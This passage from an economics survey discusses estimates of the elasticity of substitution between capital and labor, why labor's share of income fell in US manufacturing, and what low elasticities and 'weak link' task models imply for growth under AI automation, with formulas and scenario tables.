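Piketty had arguments for a high elasticity that did not depend on this calculation. He thought the elasticity had risen over time, as land gave way to forms of capital that replace labor more easily. He and Gabriel Zucman also noted that the aggregate elasticity includes customers' shifts between products as well as producers' choice of techniques. Oberfield and Raval's formula includes both, and their estimate is still below one. They also found that the elasticity in US manufacturing fell slightly after 1972, but 35 years of data from one sector are not enough to settle a claim about centuries of change.

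The other high estimate came from Loukas Karabarbounis, who had discussed Oberfield and Raval's draft, and Brent Neiman. They compared trends across countries and found that labor's share had fallen more where the price of capital goods had fallen faster. From this they estimated an elasticity of 1.25 and concluded that cheaper capital goods explained about half of the worldwide fall in labor's share.

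Oberfield and Raval regard Karabarbounis and Neiman's approach as an improvement on national time series because it uses long-run changes in many countries. But the approach required assuming that technical change either was neutral or raised only labor's productivity. Changes in the price of capital goods may also have coincided with other changes that affected labor's share. Most countries import nearly all their capital goods, so these prices often fall after a country opens up to trade, and governments often carry out other reforms at the same time.

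Glover and Short (2019), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, found a different problem. Karabarbounis and Neiman used the price of capital goods as a proxy for the rental price, which also depends on the return investors require. In standard growth theory, this return is high while consumption grows fast and falls as growth slows.

Some years after a large drop in the price of machines, that price can have almost stopped falling while their rental price is still coming down, because consumption growth is still slowing. If the elasticity is slightly above one, labor's share is still falling too. An economist who looks only at machine prices sees labor's share fall while prices barely change, and concludes that the elasticity is far above one. If the true elasticity is below one, the same mistake makes it look too low.

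After adding consumption growth, Glover and Short got an average elasticity of 0.97, statistically indistinguishable from one. This removes the support for an elasticity well above one, but it is still higher than Oberfield and Raval's 0.5 to 0.7. Glover and Short argue that remaining errors in the data push their estimates toward one, so better data would probably give a lower figure. Their sample also covers whole economies, including poorer ones, where the true elasticity may be higher. Labor's share in their equation also depends on changes in capital's productivity, which national statistics don't record, so biased technical change could still distort their estimate.

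In 2017 the International Monetary Fund used a similar method and found an elasticity above one in developed countries and below one in emerging markets. This is the reverse of the pattern in Oberfield and Raval's 2014 draft. Glover and Short object that the IMF, too, left out consumption growth.

Raval collected 44 estimates from two surveys of the literature, together with several later ones, and found a median of 0.54, with only a few above one. Oberfield and Raval's range is therefore in line with most of the literature. But many of the studies use overlapping national data, so this agreement is weaker evidence than 44 independent measurements would be.

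### Why labor's share fell

Labor's share of income in US manufacturing fell from about 73 percent in 1970 to 55 percent in 2011, although with an elasticity below one, cheaper and more plentiful capital should have raised it. Oberfield and Raval used their elasticity to calculate how much the change in factor prices alone would have moved labor's share, and attributed the rest to biased technical change. Relative to the rental price of capital, wages rose about 2 percent a year from 1970 to 1999 and about 1.4 percent a year from 2000 to 2010. The table gives the results in percentage points.

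| Period | Change in labor's share | Due to factor prices | Due to biased technical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1999 | −7.6 | +3.0 | −10.6 |
| 2000–2010 | −8.7 | +0.9 | −9.7 |

Biased technical change lowered labor's share by about 20 percentage points in total. Factor prices raised it by about 0.1 percentage point a year both before and after 2000, so they can't explain why the decline sped up.

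The split between factor prices and biased technical change depends heavily on the elasticity. With an assumed elasticity of 2, the rise in wages relative to the cost of capital would itself have lowered labor's share, and biased technical change would account for only 7 points, none of them before 2000. Other choices matter less. Oberfield and Raval attributed 17.5 points to biased technical change with a different measure of the return on capital, and about 23 when they treated all profits as income from capital that the statistics had missed.

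Slower wage growth accounts for about a fifth of the decline in labor's share. Annual real wage growth in manufacturing was 1.9 percentage points lower after 1970 than from 1954 to 1969. Oberfield and Raval calculate that if wages had kept growing at the earlier pace, labor's share in 2010 would have been 59 percent instead of 55.

The 20 points reflect more than automation. Oberfield and Raval attribute about 8.5 of them to a rise in profits as a share of value added, which could reflect higher markups. More than half of that rise came after 2000. Their 2014 draft divided the total differently, attributing about 7 points to faster growth in industries with low labor shares and nearly 13 to changes within industries.

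Trade is another possible explanation for the fall in labor's share. Raval cites work by Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin suggesting that growing exposure to imports could explain about 85 percent of the fall in payroll's share of income across the US economy between 1993 and 2010. But in their 2014 draft Oberfield and Raval found that after 1990 the industries that grew most, such as computers and chemicals, also had the largest falls in labor's share. This pattern doesn't fit the simple explanation that the labor-heavy parts of an industry move abroad. It could fit automation or a form of offshoring in which firms send labor-heavy tasks abroad and expand the rest of their production at home.

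Automation can lower labor's share even when capital and labor are gross complements. When a firm buys more of the machines it already has, its technology stays the same, and labor's share rises if the elasticity is below one. A machine that takes over work only people could do changes the technology, and the elasticity doesn't limit how much that change can affect labor's share.

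## What the estimate implies for AI automation and explosive growth, 2020–2026

If firms only buy more of the machines they already have, an elasticity below one puts a ceiling on output. To find the ceiling, take the CES formula with labor and technology fixed, and measure output and capital as multiples of today's levels:

Y = [α·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α is capital's share of income today. When σ is below one, the exponent on K is negative, so the capital term shrinks toward zero as capital grows, and output approaches

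(1/(1 − α))^(σ/(1−σ))

times its present level. The table shows this ceiling for a capital share of 35 percent.

| Elasticity | Highest possible output, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.6 | 1.9 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times |
| 0.9 | 48 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.6, ten times as much capital would raise output by only about 62 percent, and capital's share would fall to about 10 percent.

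These figures are only illustrations, because they stretch Oberfield and Raval's estimate far beyond the data behind it.

If the elasticity is above one, output has no ceiling, but growth may still stop because machines wear out. Suppose an economy has capital worth three years of output, saves 20 percent of its income and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. Even if capital and labor are perfect substitutes, output per unit of capital falls from 0.33 toward 0.12 as capital accumulates and labor's contribution becomes negligible. Saving a fifth of that output adds only 2.3 percent a year to the capital stock, less than the 5 percent that wears out. For growth to continue forever, capital would have to become about 2.1 times as productive, or about 6 times as productive if the elasticity were 2.

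### Whether AI would change the elasticity

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey they revised in 2025, accept that capital and labor are not gross substitutes today. They define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. In the simplest case, machines can do everything workers do, and output is

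Y = A·K + B·L

where A is roughly the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is high enough and stays constant, output grows at a steady, rapid rate. If A keeps rising, the growth rate itself keeps rising, which is what economists mean by explosive growth. In both cases labor's share falls toward zero.

In one of their models, an economy can reach this point without a sudden breakthrough in AI. Firms can buy equipment that workers use, or robots that replace workers. At first wages are too low to make robots worth building, but wages rise as the economy grows, and eventually firms build them. If capital's share is 35 percent, this happens once capital per worker exceeds 0.54 times the price of a robot that can replace one worker. With $200,000 of capital per worker, firms would build any such robot that cost less than about $370,000, provided it wore out no faster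 than other equipment.

In this imaginary economy, an economist would measure an elasticity of exactly one before robots become profitable to use. Once they are profitable, capital and labor are perfect substitutes at the margin, and the economist could not have predicted this from the earlier data. For the same reason, an estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 from factories in 1987–2007 can't rule out explosive growth.

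In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They cite Oberfield and Raval as part of the evidence that, in the past, the return on capital fell quickly as capital accumulated. They also argue that if capital had already been a gross substitute for labor, accumulation could have sustained growth by itself, and each technical advance could have raised the growth rate permanently. Instead, the richest economies have grown fairly steadily. This growth argument works better against a very high elasticity than against Piketty's 1.3 to 1.6, because in the example above, an elasticity of 1.5 would sustain endless growth only if capital became about 17 times as productive.

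Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital and labor gross substitutes, though they don't say when this will happen. Robots would then stay useful as their numbers grew, and capital's share of income would rise toward 100 percent.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will make substitution easier and raise capital's share, but objects that a rising share need not reach 100 percent. Unless labor becomes worthless, the share can reach 100 percent only if capital keeps accumulating forever. People will keep saving only if the return covers depreciation plus the 3 to 5 percent a year they want for waiting. If the return drops below that, accumulation stops and capital's share levels off, perhaps at 60 or 70 percent.

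This condition is demanding. In the example economy, if savers want a 4 percent return on top of 5 percent depreciation and technology stays fixed, accumulation with an elasticity of 2 stops when capital's share reaches about 45 percent. The elasticity would have to be above about 5 for accumulation to continue forever. Albrecht adds that fast progress makes AI equipment obsolete sooner, which raises depreciation. At 10 percent depreciation, capital would not earn enough to sustain accumulation even if it were a perfect substitute for labor.

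But fast progress also makes new machines more productive. At 4 percent improvement a year, capital would become 2.1 times as productive in about 19 years, and at 10 percent it would take 8. Albrecht's objection is therefore strong if AI only makes substitution somewhat easier, but weaker if machines can do all work and keep improving.

Land and natural resources could also limit growth. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which resources always receive 5 percent of income. Full automation then cannot make growth explosive, but it raises long-run growth from about 1.5 times the rate of technical progress to 20 times that rate. If technology improved 1 percent a year, a fully automated economy would grow 20 percent a year. If resources were instead a gross complement to everything else, growth would eventually stop.

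### Tasks that hold back output

To study an economy that has automated only some of its work, economists use a task model. Output depends on many tasks, and either machines or people can do each one:

Y = [Σ Y_i^((τ−1)/τ)]^(τ/(τ−1)), with Y_i = a_i·K_i + b_i·L_i

Y_i is the output of task i, and a_i and b_i are the productivities of capital and labor at that task. The task elasticity, τ, measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. Within a task, machines can replace people completely. But if τ is below one, the tasks are complements, and a shortage of any one of them limits total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links".

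The capital-labor elasticity in this model is higher than the task elasticity, because firms also shift some tasks to machines when wages rise. Suppose making a product takes 100 tasks in fixed proportions, so the task elasticity, τ, is zero. Machines do 40 of the tasks and workers do 60, with one machine or one worker per task. If wages rise 10 percent and firms respond by switching one task to machines, the ratio of machines to workers rises from 40/60 to 41/59, or by about 4 percent. The capital-labor elasticity is therefore about 0.4.

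Jones and Tonetti use this reasoning to treat published capital-labor elasticities, including Oberfield and Raval's, as upper limits on τ. This makes sense for Oberfield and Raval's estimate because differences in local wages last long enough for plants to change which tasks they automate. The upper limit also makes the estimate relevant to AI, even though it covers a period before modern AI. If the capital-labor elasticity is at most 0.7, the task elasticity in this model is lower still, and the remaining human tasks can greatly limit output.

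Oberfield and Raval's range sets only an upper limit on τ, so it would allow 0.1 or 0.5 as well as the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti chose. Estimates of how easily one occupation's work replaces another's are a more direct measure, but they range from below one to above one.

Jones and Tonetti also looked at computers, whose share of US business income fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently as computing power became vastly cheaper and more plentiful. This is what would happen if computers complemented the other inputs. The share fell even though computers also took on new tasks in those years, which should have raised it.

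Software seems to have moved in the opposite direction. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (*Is Software Eating the World?*, 2026) note that the income shares of software-related assets have been rising. They propose estimating the elasticity of substitution between AI capital (software, data and computing power) and labor from how the two income shares change as AI capital gets cheaper relative to wages.

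But this method runs into the identification problem that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez described: if software takes over new tasks while it gets cheaper, its share can rise even when the elasticity is below one. Bontadini and colleagues point out further difficulties:

- A few companies that build the leading models account for most AI investment, so national figures may reflect substitution inside those companies.
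- When a firm rents AI through the cloud, the statistics often count the expense as a purchased service and credit the capital income to the software industry.
- Firms have to reorganize their work before AI pays off, so the response in the first years understates the long-run elasticity.

Bontadini and colleagues estimated how demand for each input responds to the prices of the others, and their results fit an economy with weak links and too little investment in reorganization. Their price index for AI services, taken alone, suggested that AI would spread widely. The evidence so far does not show that AI capital has become a gross substitute for labor across the economy.

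### How far weak links slow growth

Suppose AI did some set of tasks at no cost and without limit, and those tasks now account for a fraction s of GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(τ/(1−τ))

which is the ceiling formula again, with the task elasticity in place of the capital-labor one. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if τ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3. All cognitive work that people do is about a third of GDP. Automating it would raise GDP by less than 20 percent if τ is 0.3 and by 50 percent if it is 0.5. If τ were 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

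This calculation holds the output of every other task fixed, as if the displaced workers stayed idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, automating cognitive work would raise GDP by about 48 percent at τ = 0.3 and double it at τ = 0.5. The formula alone therefore overstates how much weak links would limit the gain in GDP once people had changed jobs.

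In their full model, Jones and Tonetti let automation spread over time and speed up research, which leads to further automation. They based the pace on history, asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and judge when machines had taken them over. They concluded that the share of automated tasks in US business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They also calculated that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. That minimum falls to 0.1 points if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT judged.

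Jones and Tonetti then ran two versions of the model forward, both with τ at 0.3. If AI continues the historical pattern of US business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If such tasks remain, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

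Infinite income is shorthand for growth without limit in the model. Even so, the result is a counterexample to the claim that a low elasticity rules out explosive growth. In the faster version, growth explodes even though tasks are strong complements, because machines eventually take over every task. Weak links delay the explosion by decades, but they prevent it only if some are permanent.

Charles Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Anthropic Institute whose model has much faster near-term growth. The paper sets τ at 0.5 and traces three scenarios to the start of 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of the work that people did in 2024, and firms use it for 60 percent of the work it can do. AI does nine-tenths of the work it is used for without a person, and no new human tasks appear. GDP grows 15.4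 percent in the final year and ends up 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

The table compares Korinek and colleagues' scenarios with Jones and Tonetti's two versions. The pace of automation is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. For the scenarios, it is an average for mid-2026 to 2030, calculated from their assumptions without counting new tasks.

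| Scenario | Task elasticity | Pace of automation | Annual GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | 0.3 | 1.7% at the start | 2.5% in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | 0.3 | about 4% at the start | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.5 | about 0.4% | 2.4% in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 0.5 | about 2.4% | 5.4% in 2030 |
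| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 0.5 | about 9% | 15.4% in 2030 |

The rows are not fully comparable, because Korinek and colleagues add AI to an economy that would grow 2 percent a year anyway. But their three scenarios use the same task elasticity, and growth still ranges from 2.4 to 15.4 percent. The scenarios differ in their assumptions about how much AI can do, how quickly firms adopt it and how much it saves. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to them.

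The 15.4 percent is also not explosive growth. AI affects only cognitive work in this model, and research does not speed up automation. The growth comes from AI spreading through a limited set of tasks, and it would slow once that spread was complete. Korinek and colleagues left out robotics, which is largely why their analysis stops at 2030.

Labor's share falls from 60 to 45 percent in the extreme scenario, even though tasks are complements. Machines take over 27 percent of the work people did, which by itself would raise capital's share from 40 to 56 percent. The automated tasks then become much cheaper, and because more of them can't easily replace other tasks, spending on them falls. This lowers capital's share to about 51 percent. Demand for machines then grows faster than supply, which raises their rental price and brings capital's share to 55 percent.

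*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a July 2026 blog post by Bayesian Investor, describes Jones and Tonetti's model with a task elasticity of 0.2 and growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario. A lower elasticity alone would slow growth, so these figures must also rest on faster automation than in the March version.

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link. Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about timing. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labor as well as a typical person by about 2030, while Jones and Tonetti's slower version implies the 2040s or later. The earlier date assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks will extend to physical ones.

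Until machines can do every essential task, the task elasticity still determines how much the remaining human work holds back output, and the capital-labor estimates limit how high that elasticity can plausibly be. Once machines can do every essential task, Bayesian Investor expects energy to be the main constraint. How much an energy shortage would slow growth depends on how easily other inputs can replace energy, which Oberfield and Raval did not estimate.
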